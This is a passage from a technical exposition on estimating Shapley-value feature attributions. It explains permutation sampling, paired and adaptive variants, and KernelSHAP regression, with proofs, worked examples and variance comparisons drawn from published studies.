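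Before 2025, they also trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each network, they used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on images. The tabular SHAP values were estimated from 500 coalitions, but most of those datasets had only about ten features, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

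The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which attributions do reveal the effect of each feature. It concerns changes near the input, whereas a Shapley value compares the input with a baseline that may be far away, and Shapley values can still be used to divide up that difference. Conditional replacement with dependent features also falls outside the theorem as stated, because it breaks the linearity premise: in the copied-feature example, a feature with no function of its own gets 1/2. However, the one-feature argument still applies to conditional replacement. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as ruling out any attribution method that meets a few reasonable requirements, which is broader than what the theorem proves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds for sufficiently small changes where complete and linear methods fail.

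They advise stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. One can test whether a network responds to a feature by changing that feature many times and looking at the output. For ten features and a network whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a 1% response to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

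## Permutation sampling

A game's Shapley values are averages over all $d!$ orders in which the features can join. Permutation sampling averages over a random selection of those orders instead.

### The algorithm and its cost

The method has four steps:

1. Draw an order of the $d$ features at random, with all orders equally likely.
2. Evaluate $v(\emptyset)$, the output with no features present.
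3. Add the features one at a time in that order. After each addition, evaluate $v$ again and record the change as the contribution of the feature just added.
4. Repeat for $m$ orders and average the contributions recorded for each feature.

With $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_m$ for the drawn orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ for the features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[v(P_i^{\pi_k} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi_k})\right].$$

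Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2022) explain in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that each order takes $d+1$ evaluations of $v$, because the value after adding one feature is also the value before adding the next. Computing both values separately for every feature would take $2d$ evaluations. All orders start from the empty coalition and end at the full one, so a program that stores those two values needs only $m(d-1)+2$ evaluations for $m$ orders. For 20 features and 100 orders, that is 1,902 evaluations, compared with 1,048,576 for the exact calculation. If $v$ is an average over 100 background rows, each evaluation takes 100 runs of the model, so the 1,902 evaluations take 190,200 runs.

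In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues divided each image into 256 tiles and explained the output of ResNet50, an image classifier from 2015. They used a single black baseline and 100 orders, which required 25,700 evaluations and took about 40 seconds on one graphics processor.

Permutation sampling is almost as old as the Shapley value. Mann and Shapley sampled random orders in 1960 to study voting power in the US electoral college. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009) developed this into a general method in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) applied it to classifiers in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*.

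Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to replace methods that masked only one feature at a time. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if either of two features is 1, and both features are 1. Masking either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so those methods assign no importance to either. If masked features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output with both masked is 3/4. Unmasking either feature raises this to 1, and unmasking the other then adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/8.

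### Why the total and the zeros are exact

Efficiency holds for every order. The intermediate values cancel, as the previous section showed for the order 3, 1, 4, 2, so the contributions sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$. The averaged contributions therefore have the same sum, however many orders are sampled.

Permutation sampling satisfies the dummy property. If feature $i$ is a dummy, then $v(P \cup \{i\}) = v(P)$ for every set $P$ of features that might precede it, so all its recorded contributions are zero, and so is their average.

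Efficiency and the dummy property therefore hold in every run, even with a single order. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026), which uses the method to divide a climate model's response among its causes, lists both as exact at every sample size. Because the total is always correct, it is no evidence that the estimate is accurate. In the running example, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives (0, 0, 1, 0), which sums to the correct total of 1 but gives nothing to two of the three features that matter.

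The proofs assume that $v$ is fixed. To save time, a sampler can draw one background row $y$ for each order instead of averaging over all the rows. If it keeps that row for the whole order, the contributions sum to $f(x) - f(y)$. The final attributions then sum to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the rows drawn, which generally differs from the average over the full background data. If the sampler draws a new row for each feature, the intermediate values no longer cancel. A feature that the network ignores still gets exactly zero if both evaluations in each difference use the same row.

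### Symmetry holds only on average

In the running example, each order gives all the credit to whichever of features 1, 2 and 3 is added last. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives (0, 0, 1, 0) and its reverse gives (1, 0, 0, 0). Their mean is (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), so feature 2 gets the same attribution as feature 4, the dummy, although the output can't be 1 without feature 2.

The expected attributions are still (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0). Swapping two interchangeable features in an order swaps their contributions, and the swapped order is just as likely as the original, so interchangeable features have equal expected attributions in any game.

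We can calculate how far apart they will be in a single run. In each order, the contribution of feature 1 minus that of feature 2 is 1, −1 or 0, with probability 1/3 each. This difference has mean 0 and variance 2/3, so after $m$ independent orders the difference between the two attributions has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3m}} \approx \frac{0.816}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

With 100 orders this is 0.08, about a quarter of the attribution itself, and a difference of 0.1 between two interchangeable features would be unremarkable. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 takes about 6,700 orders. Exact equality among the three features is impossible with 100 orders, because each attribution is a whole number of hundredths and 100 is not divisible by 3. (In practice nobody would sample here, since the game has only 16 coalitions.)

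Using each sampled order twice, the second time with two chosen features swapped, guarantees that those features receive equal attributions if they are interchangeable. Any difference between their attributions then shows that they are not. This guarantee covers only the chosen pair, and closing the sample under every possible swap would produce all $d!$ orders.

### A fixed draw as a random-order value

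Random-order values, introduced in the first section, average a feature's contributions using a probability $p(\pi)$ for each order. They satisfy efficiency, the dummy property, linearity (additivity, plus the condition that multiplying a game by a number multiplies its attributions by the same number) and monotonicity, which means that if adding a feature never lowers $v$, no attribution is negative. The game theorist Robert Weber proved the converse, that any rule with these four properties is a random-order value. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* uses this result as the first step of its derivation.

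Once the permutations are drawn, the permutation sampling estimate is the random-order value in which $p(\pi)$ is the fraction of draws that produced $\pi$. The estimate (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) is therefore the exact random-order value when the features arrive as 1, 2, 3, 4 or as 4, 3, 2, 1 with equal probability. Feature 2 always arrives between features 1 and 3, the other two essential features, so it never completes the set.

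A rule that uses a fixed set of feature orders can break only one of Shapley's axioms, symmetry. If it satisfied symmetry in every game, it would be the Shapley value, by the uniqueness theorem. So if the rule gives the wrong attributions for some game, it must also give interchangeable features unequal attributions in some game, though not necessarily the same one.

Sampled attributions are sure to satisfy linearity only if all the games use the same sampled feature orders. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two networks' outputs. If a user explains all three with the same orders, the two networks' attributions add up exactly to the combined model's. If the user draws new orders each time, they add up only on average. Similarly, estimates for two models are sure to satisfy Lundberg and Lee's consistency condition only if both runs use the same orders. It is therefore good practice to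 reuse the orders when comparing models, for example by fixing the random seed.

### Separate orders for each feature

Unlike the algorithm above, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm estimates each feature's attribution separately. For feature $i$, it draws a random order and a random background row $y$. It then runs the model twice, both times with actual values for the features that precede $i$ and values from $y$ for those that follow. Feature $i$ has its actual value in the first run and its value from $y$ in the second. The algorithm averages the difference between the two outputs over $m$ draws and repeats this with new draws for each feature, which takes $2md$ model runs for $d$ features.

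This variant keeps the dummy property for features that the model ignores, because the two runs give the same output. It loses efficiency, because different features' contributions come from different orders and their intermediate values do not cancel. In the running example with its single baseline, the estimate for each of features 1, 2 and 3 has variance $2/(9m)$. The estimates are now independent, so their sum has variance $2/(3m)$. With 100 draws per feature, the sum has a standard deviation of 0.08 around the correct total of 1.

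Chen and colleagues describe a standard correction that restores efficiency in every run by dividing the gap between the actual and required totals equally among all the features. The corrected list is never farther from the exact Shapley values in Euclidean distance than the uncorrected one, because it is the closest list to the uncorrected one that has the required total, and the exact values also have that total. But the correction also gives dummies a share of the gap, so the dummy property holds only on average. In the running example, feature 4's attribution goes from exactly zero to a random number with a standard deviation of 0.02.

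The advantage of separate draws is that some features can receive more of them than others. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014), an adaptive version begins with a minimum number of draws per feature and uses them to estimate the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of each feature's contributions. It then gives each further draw to the feature for which

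$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i} - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i + 1}$$

is largest, where $m_i$ is the number of draws that feature $i$ has had so far. This is the amount by which one more draw would reduce the expected squared error. A dummy has zero variance and gets no draws beyond the minimum, whereas sampling with shared orders spends an evaluation on every dummy in every order.

This can matter a lot when many features are irrelevant. In experiments on pre-2025 tree models, Chen and colleagues added 100 irrelevant features to a data set that had ten. The estimates converged more slowly, but the adaptive methods were affected least.

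Adaptive sampling can also miss features with rare effects. Suppose a model returns 1 only if ten features are all present. Each feature contributes only when it comes last, which happens in a tenth of the orders, so a given feature has a 35% chance of showing no effect in the ten initial draws. Its estimated variance is then zero, and the rule stops sampling it as long as any other feature has shown some variation. An essential feature therefore ends up with an attribution of zero.

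### An order and its reverse

Paired sampling, a common improvement to the shared-order method, uses each drawn order together with its reverse. In 2018, Lundberg stated in the documentation for the SHAP software that a single pair gives the exact Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two features. Mayer and Wüthrich could find no published proof of this, so they wrote one.

Suppose the game has the form

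$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{j \in S} a_j + \sum_{\{j,k\} \subseteq S} b_{jk},$$

where $a_j$ is the effect of feature $j$ alone and $b_{jk}$ is the extra effect of having both $j$ and $k$. When feature $i$ joins, it adds $a_i$ plus $b_{ik}$ for every feature $k$ already present. In the reverse order, the features already present are exactly those that came after $i$ before. Between them, the two orders thus count $a_i$ twice and each $b_{ik}$ once, so the average contribution is

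$$a_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k \neq i} b_{ik}.$$

This attribution does not depend on the order drawn. It equals the Shapley value, because symmetry requires each pair of features to share its joint effect equally.

The three-player game from the first section illustrates this, because its only interaction is between players 2 and 3. The order 1, 2, 3 gives contributions of (1, 2, 5), and the reverse gives (1, 3, 4). Their mean is (1, 2.5, 4.5), which equals the exact Shapley values.

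Every game is a sum of scaled unanimity games, each of which adds some amount when a particular group of features is complete. In a single order, the group's last member receives the whole amount. In the reverse order, the member that was originally first receives it. A pair therefore splits the amount between the group's first and last members, which is correct for a group of two. The result fails for larger interactions because the features in between receive nothing. In the running example, the omitted feature is whichever of 1, 2 and 3 comes between the other two. If ten features all have to be present, eight of them receive nothing from a single pair.

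With marginal replacement, an ensemble of decision trees has no interactions above order two if each tree uses at most two features and the output is the sum of the trees' scores. A logistic regression explained in log-odds has no interactions, so even a single permutation gives exact attributions. Converting the output to a probability generally creates interactions among all the features, and a deep network has no built-in limit on interaction order. If the attributions computed from two different pairs differ by more than rounding error, some interaction involves at least three features, but two pairs can agree even when such interactions exist.

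For games with larger interactions, pairing reduces the error only if a feature's contributions in an order and its reverse tend to err in opposite directions. According to Mitchell and colleagues, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 plus the correlation between the two contributions, compared with using the same number of independent orders. In the running example, a feature can't be both the first and the last of the three, so the correlation is −1/2 and pairing halves the variance.

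The table shows standard deviations in the running example for the methods described so far, and the number of evaluations each method needs when the program does not store values between orders or draws.

| Method | Evaluations | Attribution of feature 1 | Feature 1 minus feature 2 | Sum of attributions | Attribution of feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent orders | 500 | 0.047 | 0.082 | 0 | 0 |
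| 50 orders and their reverses | 500 | 0.033 | 0.058 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 separate draws per feature | 800 | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.082 | 0 |
| The same, with the gap divided equally | 800 | 0.039 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.020 |

Pairing can also make the estimates worse. Suppose $v(S) = 1$ when $S$ contains an odd number of three features, and 0 otherwise. In any order, the features contribute 1, −1 and 1 as they are added. Reversing the order leaves the same feature in the middle, so every feature gets the same contribution as before and the second order adds no information. Such games may be uncommon in practice. In pre-2025 tests on tree models for six tabular data sets, Mitchell and colleagues found that reversed pairs had lower error than the other established sampling methods every time.

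### Features in separate blocks

Often a game is a sum of smaller games played by separate groups of features. A credit model might add one score based on income and debts to another based on past payments. Write $A_1, \dots, A_K$ for the groups, which we can call blocks, and suppose that

$$v(S) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k(S \cap A_k).$$

Mayer and Wüthrich prove that permutation sampling then gives each block exactly the right total, even from a single order. When a feature from block $A_k$ joins, only $v_k$ changes, by an amount that depends only on which members of $A_k$ are already present. When the block's contributions are added, the intermediate values of $v_k$ therefore cancel, as in the proof of efficiency, leaving $v_k(A_k) - v_k(\emptyset)$. This is also the sum of the block's exact Shapley values.

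Efficiency is the special case in which all the features form one block, and the dummy property is the case in which a feature forms a block by itself and adds nothing. A feature that forms its own block and always adds the same amount gets exactly that amount in every run.

One of Mayer and Wüthrich's examples has five features. The first two form a block with no interactions beyond order two, while the other three form a block with an interaction of order three. They compared the exact Shapley values with the estimate from a single order and its reverse:

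| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Total for 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.1116 | 0.5998 | 0.7837 | 0.2719 |
| One order and its reverse | −0.8153 | −0.1830 | −1.5522 | 1.4810 | 0.3431 | 0.2719 |

The pair gives exact values for features 1 and 2, regardless of what happens in the other block. That block's total is also correct, but feature 4 gets about two and a half times its true value, and features 4 and 5 are ranked in the wrong order. KernelSHAP has no such guarantee for blocks.

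The result is also a check on whether a model treats a group of features separately. If the group's total changes from one order to another, the group interacts with features outside it. Mayer and Wüthrich suggest using the covariances between features' contributions across many orders to look for unknown blocks. The covariances are zero for features in different blocks, because the relative order of one block's members is independent of the relative order of another's. Estimates from a finite sample are only close to zero, so the user has to decide which to treat as zero.

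### Better-spread orders

Independent random orders can resemble one another by chance, which wastes evaluations. Mitchell and colleagues tested several ways to spread the orders out. One method places them on a sphere, each directly opposite its reverse. It then uses the orders nearest to $d-1$ directions at right angles to one another, and those nearest to the opposite directions. On the tree models, for all six data sets, this method was about as accurate as reversed pairs with small samples and more accurate with larger ones.

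Another approach, kernel herding, picks each new order to be as unlike the previous ones as possible. In theory, its error falls in proportion to $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt{m}$. It did well on data sets with 8 and 10 features, but did worse than reversed pairs on those with 90 and 107. Sobol sequences are a standard way of spreading points evenly, and Mitchell and colleagues adapted them to orders. This method did best on all eight test images for ResNet50.

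Choosing the orders more carefully preserves efficiency and the dummy property as long as the attributions are an ordinary average over those orders. Sequential Bayesian quadrature gives the orders unequal weights that need not sum to 1. Dummy features still get zero, but the attributions sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$ multiplied by the total weight, so efficiency fails unless the user rescales the weights to sum to 1.

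## Kernel-weighted regression

KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values of all the features at once by fitting a linear regression to the game and using the fitted coefficients as the attributions. Each data point is a coalition $S$, the target is $v(S)$, and the predictors are $d$ binary variables that indicate which features are in $S$.

### The Shapley kernel

The regression approximates the game by an additive one, in which each feature adds a fixed amount whatever the other features do:

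$$u(S) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i.$$

It chooses the coefficients that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors,

$$\sum_{S \subseteq D} \mu(S)\,[v(S) - u(S)]^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

where $s$ is the number of features in $S$. The weight $\mu(S)$ is the Shapley kernel. For the empty coalition ($s=0$) and the full one ($s=d$) the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite. Any error on these two coalitions would make the whole sum infinite, so the regression has to fit both exactly. This fixes $\beta_0 = v(\emptyset)$ and forces the other coefficients to sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, which is efficiency.

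When the sum covers every coalition, the coefficients that minimise it are exactly the Shapley values. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit this theorem to a 1988 paper by Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee reached it in 2017 by starting from LIME, an earlier explanation method that fits a weighted linear model to a network's outputs on masked inputs. LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would give the Shapley values instead. They mention in a footnote that they found an equivalent formulation from econometrics while preparing the paper.

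In the running example, the kernel gives a weight of 1/4 to each coalition of one or three features and 1/8 to each pair. The best additive fit has a coefficient of 1/3 for each of features 1, 2 and 3, and 0 for feature 4. This fit describes the game poorly. For example, it predicts 2/3 for the coalition $\{1,2,4\}$, whose actual value is 0. The theorem holds despite the poor fit because the weighted errors balance out over the full set of coalitions, leaving the coefficients correct.

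### Solving the regression

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write out the solution. They rescale the finite weights into probabilities $p(S)$ that sum to 1, and represent each coalition by a vector $z$ with a 1 for every feature present and a 0 for every feature absent. With $Z$ for a coalition drawn at random from $p$, and $\mathbf{1}$ for the vector of ones, the problem is to minimise

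$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(v(\emptyset) + Z^\top\beta - v(Z)\right)^2\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf{1}^\top\beta = v(D) - v(\emptyset).$$

The solution depends on two averages, $A = \mathbb{E}[ZZ^\top]$ and $b = \mathbb{E}[Z\,(v(Z) - v(\emptyset))]$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $A\beta = b - \nu\mathbf{1}$, where the number $\nu$ has to be whatever makes the coefficients sum correctly. Solving for both gives

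$$\beta = A^{-1}\left(b - \mathbf{1}\,\frac{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1} b - v(D) + v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf{1}^\top A^{-1}\mathbf{1}}\right).$$

The matrix $A$ has nothing to do with the model. Its entry for features $i$ and $j$ is the probability that a random coalition contains both, which is 1/2 on the diagonal and the same smaller number everywhere else. The formula therefore simplifies to

$$\beta_i = \frac{v(D) - v(\emptyset)}{d} + 2H\,(b_i - \bar b), \qquad H = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1},$$

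where $\bar b$ is the average of the $b_i$. Every feature starts with an equal share of the total, and then gains or loses according to whether the coalitions that contain it have high outputs.

We can now check that these coefficients are the Shapley values. Subtracting $\beta_j$ from $\beta_i$ and inserting the kernel gives

$$\beta_i - \beta_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{s!\,(d-s-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\left[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\})\right].$$

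The Shapley values for $i$ and $j$, written in subset form, differ by the same expression as their regression coefficients. The Shapley values and the coefficients also have the same total, so they are identical.

In the running example, only $\{1,2,3\}$ and the full coalition have a non-zero output, and the probability of $\{1,2,3\}$ is 1/11. So $b = (1/11, 1/11, 1/11, 0)$ and $H = 11/6$. Features 1, 2 and 3 each get $1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3$, and feature 4 gets $1/4 - 1/4 = 0$.

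### Fitting a sample of coalitions

Computing $b$ exactly takes all $2^d$ evaluations, so KernelSHAP fits the regression to $n$ randomly drawn coalitions. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, describe the usual way of drawing them. The program first picks a size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(d-s))$, and then picks $s$ of the features at random. With 20 features, about 30% of the draws have either one feature or 19, and fewer than 3% have ten. (When the budget allows, KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition of a given size instead, as *RelShap* (2026) notes.)

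Each draw then counts equally in the regression, since the kernel has already determined how often each coalition comes up, and a coalition drawn three times counts three times. The estimate uses the same formula as before, with sample averages in place of $A$ and $b$:

$$\hat A = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n z_k z_k^\top, \qquad \hat b = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n z_k\,\left(v(z_k) - v(\emptyset)\right).$$

The constraint is also the same, and enforcing it requires only $v(\emptyset)$ and $v(D)$, so efficiency holds in every run. Olsen and Jullum mention that an implementation can replace the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million. The sum of the attributions is then off by a negligible amount.

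### How interactions leak into a dummy

Suppose in the running example the program draws $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$. The output is 0 for all three, so the regression can fit them perfectly by giving features 1, 2 and 3 coefficients of 0. The coefficients must sum to 1, so feature 4 gets a coefficient of 1 and the estimate is (0, 0, 0, 1). This gives all the credit to the one feature that the model ignores, even though the sum is correct and the regression has no error on any sampled coalition.

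Adding the complements $\{2,3,4\}$, $\{3,4\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ changes the estimate to (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2). All six coalitions have output 0, and each contains exactly one of features 1 and 4, so the regression cannot distinguish those two features. Symmetry fails as well, because features 1, 2 and 3 are interchangeable in the game but receive different attributions. The coalition that would distinguish feature 4 is $\{1,2,3\}$, which ten random draws miss with probability 0.39.

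To see where such errors come from in general, let $r(S)$ be the part of $v(S)$ that the exact additive fit misses:

$$r(S) = v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i.$$

Write the estimate as the exact Shapley values plus an error $\delta$. Substituting this into the regression shows that $\delta$ minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^n \left[r(S_k) - \sum_{i\in S_k}\delta_i\right]^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^d \delta_i = 0.$$

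So the error solves a second regression, whose data are the misfits $r(S_k)$. A regression's coefficients are a linear function of its data, which Olsen and Jullum write as a matrix multiplied by the list of sampled values. The matrix depends only on which coalitions the program drew.

The misfits for $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ are $-1/3$, $-2/3$ and $-2/3$, and they come entirely from the interaction among features 1, 2 and 3. To fit them, the second regression gives each of those features an error of $-1/3$, and the constraint forces feature 4 to have an error of $+1$. A feature can thus get a large attribution because of an interaction that doesn't involve it.

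If the game is additive, every misfit is zero and so is the error. Mayer and Wüthrich point out that the estimate is then exact as soon as the sample determines a unique solution. For other games, they derive the variance of the estimate in large samples. With the Shapley kernel it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i) \approx \frac{4H^2}{n}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(S)^2\left(z_i - \frac{s}{d}\right)^2\right].$$

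The factor $z_i - s/d$ compares the presence of feature $i$ with the fraction of all features present. It is never zero for a coalition the program can draw, because $z_i$ is 0 or 1 and $s/d$ is strictly between them. Every coalition whose value the additive fit doesn't match exactly therefore adds to the variance of every feature's attribution, including those of the dummies. In the running example, feature 4's attribution has a standard deviation of about $0.62/\sqrt n$, or 0.028 with 500 draws.

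Permutation sampling avoids this because it evaluates nested coalitions, each adding one feature to the last. If the regression's sample happens to be nested too, such as $\{1\}$, $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$, the regression can fit all three values exactly, and each coefficient equals the change in output when its feature is added. The result is (0, 0, 1, 0), the same as permutation sampling gives for the order 1, 2, 3, 4. It violates symmetry, but the dummy gets exactly zero because $\{1,2,3\}$ and the full coalition differ only in feature 4. A random sample of coalitions rarely contains such a pair for every feature.

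### Bias and the unbiased version

Symmetry and the dummy property would at least hold on average if the estimate's expected value were the Shapley value. Covert and Lee could not establish whether the estimate is unbiased in this sense, because it multiplies the inverse of one random quantity, $\hat A$, by another, $\hat b$. Mayer and Wüthrich say that one can't call it unbiased, because some samples leave the regression without a unique solution. In a four-feature game, for instance, features 1 and 2 might be both present or both absent in every draw, which has a probability of about 0.0004 with ten draws. The sample then determines only the sum of their coefficients.

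This argument does not show that the estimates are biased when they do exist, and in practice any bias seems tiny. Mayer and Wüthrich found negligible bias in a four-feature game with an exponential value function, where they computed the estimate 1,000 times at each of five sample sizes and kept only samples with a unique solution.

Covert and Lee also propose a version that is provably unbiased. Since $A$ depends only on the number of features, there is no need to estimate it. Their estimator uses the exact matrix and takes only $b$ from the sample:

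$$\bar b_n = \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n z_k\,v(z_k) - \mathbb{E}[Z]\,v(\emptyset).$$

The estimate is now a linear function of $\bar b_n$, whose expected value is $b$, so the expected values of the estimated attributions are the Shapley values. Symmetry and the dummy property hold on average, and efficiency still holds in every run.

They compared the two versions on a tree model trained to predict income from census data. For one prediction, they ran each estimator 250 times and split its mean squared error into variance and squared bias. Variance made up nearly all the error in both cases and was much lower for the original KernelSHAP. They then repeated the test with 100 predictions from each of three data sets, using 256 draws per estimate. The average variances were as follows.

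| Estimator | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0208 | 0.0125 | 0.2561 |
| Unbiased, with complements | 0.0068 | 0.0066 | 0.0062 |
| Original | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |
| Original, with complements | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 |

The measured squared bias of the original version was 0.0000 on all three data sets, and Covert and Lee recommend using it despite the lack of a proof. The models they tested date from 2020 or earlier, but the gap between the two versions has a mathematical cause that does not depend on the model's age. The original version's error depends on the misfits $r(S)$, while the unbiased version's depends on the values $v(S)$. The unbiased version is therefore noisy even for a linear model, which the original explains exactly.

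In the running example, $\{1,2,3\}$ is the only coalition with a non-zero output that the program can draw. If a fraction $f$ of the draws are $\{1,2,3\}$, the unbiased version gives $1/4 + 11f/12$ to each of features 1, 2 and 3, and $1/4 - 11f/4$ to feature 4, the dummy. It therefore satisfies symmetry in every run here, but the dummy's attribution has a standard deviation of 0.035 with 500 draws. Adding 1 to every output of the model changes no Shapley value, but it raises feature 4's standard deviation to 0.097. The difference between the interchangeable features 1 and 2, which was always zero, now has a standard deviation of 0.12. Subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ from every value beforehand would undo this. The original KernelSHAP gives the same estimates with or without the added constant.

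### Coalitions with their complements

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, which evaluates the complement $D\setminus S$ along with each sampled coalition $S$. On four data sets, this reduced the number of evaluations that the original KernelSHAP needed for a given accuracy by a factor of nine on average. The factor ranged from 2.5 for breast cancer gene expression data to nearly 14 for the German credit data.

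Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP is exact when no interaction involves more than two features, the same condition under which an order and its reverse give exact values. Take $v(\emptyset) = 0$ for simplicity. Each pair of coalitions contributes to the regression only through the combination

$$\frac{v(S) + v(D) - v(D\setminus S)}{2}.$$

If two features are both in $S$, their joint effect $b_{jk}$ is part of $v(S)$ and of $v(D)$, so the combination contains all of it. If only one is in $S$, the joint effect is part of $v(D)$ alone, and the combination contains half of it. If neither is in $S$, it cancels. Each feature in $S$ therefore contributes its own effect plus half of every joint effect in which it takes part. This is its Shapley value, so the combination equals the sum of the Shapley values of the features in $S$. The regression thus has an exact additive relation to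 fit, and $d-1$ linearly independent coalitions with their complements are enough to recover it.

We can check this on the three-player game from the first section, whose Shapley values are 1, 2.5 and 4.5. We use the coalitions $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, worth 1 and 2, and their complements $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, worth 7 and 5. The full coalition is worth 8. The estimates for players 1 and 2 are $(1+8-7)/2 = 1$ and $(2+8-5)/2 = 2.5$, which leaves 4.5 for player 3.

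The running example has an interaction of order three, which is why adding the complements still left half the credit with the dummy. But pairing usually helps with such games too, and two papers from 2026 explain why. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that, for any game, paired KernelSHAP returns the same attributions as a larger paired regression that also has a coefficient for every pair of features. Pairing therefore gives the benefit of modelling all two-way interactions without estimating them. Mayer and Wüthrich's result follows, because the larger regression fits a game of order two perfectly.

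Fumagalli and colleagues trace this to a split of the game into two parts,

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(D\setminus S)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(D\setminus S)}{2}.$$

The even part of the value function gives a coalition and its complement the same value, and its Shapley values are all zero. It still adds noise to attributions estimated from a random sample of coalitions. Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement removes this noise, because the regression then separates into one problem for the even part and one for the odd part. With pairing, a regression with interactions up to any odd order also provably gives the same attributions as one that goes an order higher, which extends the pattern in *PolySHAP*.

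Mayer and Wüthrich prove that pairing never increases the variance of KernelSHAP in large samples, but their proof compares $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, so the pairs use twice as many evaluations. For the same number of evaluations, their variance formulas imply that pairing reduces the variance of a given feature's estimate only if the even part of the misfits is larger than the odd part, on a weighted average. In the running example, the even part's mean square is nine times the odd part's for every pair of coalitions with any misfit, and pairing divides the variance by five.

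The opposite happens in the previous section's game, where $v(S) = 1$ when $S$ contains an odd number of the three features. The misfits there are purely odd, so evaluating the complement adds no information, just as reversing an order added none. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore caution that pairing is not guaranteed to beat independent draws, although it did on all the data sets they tested.

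Pairing does not always help the unbiased version either. Covert and Lee prove that it lowers the variance of each entry of $\bar b_n$ in every game, but the attributions depend on differences between entries, which can become noisier. *Adalina* (2026) gives an exact condition for a related family of estimators. Pairing reduces their error only if the product of the values of a coalition and its complement is positive on average, and can increase it otherwise.

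### Regression compared with permutations

KernelSHAP uses the value of each coalition to estimate the attributions of all $d$ features, whereas permutation sampling uses it for at most two, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. Olsen and Jullum give this as the reason for KernelSHAP's greater efficiency. Using each value for every feature also allows interactions to affect the estimates for dummies. The table gives standard deviations for the running example with about 500 evaluations per method, using the large-sample formulas for KernelSHAP. The attributions sum to exactly 1 in every case.

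| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 1 minus feature 2 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent orders | 0.047 | 0.082 | 0 |
| 50 orders and their reverses | 0.033 | 0.058 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP, 500 coalitions | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.028 |
| KernelSHAP, 250 coalitions and complements | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.012 |

Paired KernelSHAP halves the error for the features that matter, compared with paired orders, and in return feature 4 no longer gets exactly zero.

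The same leakage occurs between separate blocks of features. In Mayer and Wüthrich's five-feature game from the previous section, a single order and its reverse gave feature 1 its exact Shapley value of −0.8153. Paired KernelSHAP with 100 draws gives −0.8593. The interaction among features 3, 4 and 5 in the other block causes this error of about 5%.

That error arises because the regression weights each coalition by the number of times it was sampled, which only approximates the kernel. It occurs even when the sample contains every coalition, as 100 pairs usually will, since they amount to 200 evaluations and the game has only 30 coalitions besides the empty and full ones. Olsen and Jullum regard the random weighting as a flaw in the method and replace the counts with fixed weights.

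Mayer and Wüthrich ran a similar test on a game with nine features in three separate blocks. One feature order and its reverse reproduce the third block's exact total of −0.7954, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 draws gives −0.9400. Since the overall sum is always correct, the other two blocks together must have received 0.1446 too much. KernelSHAP's errors can therefore spread beyond the group of features that causes them.

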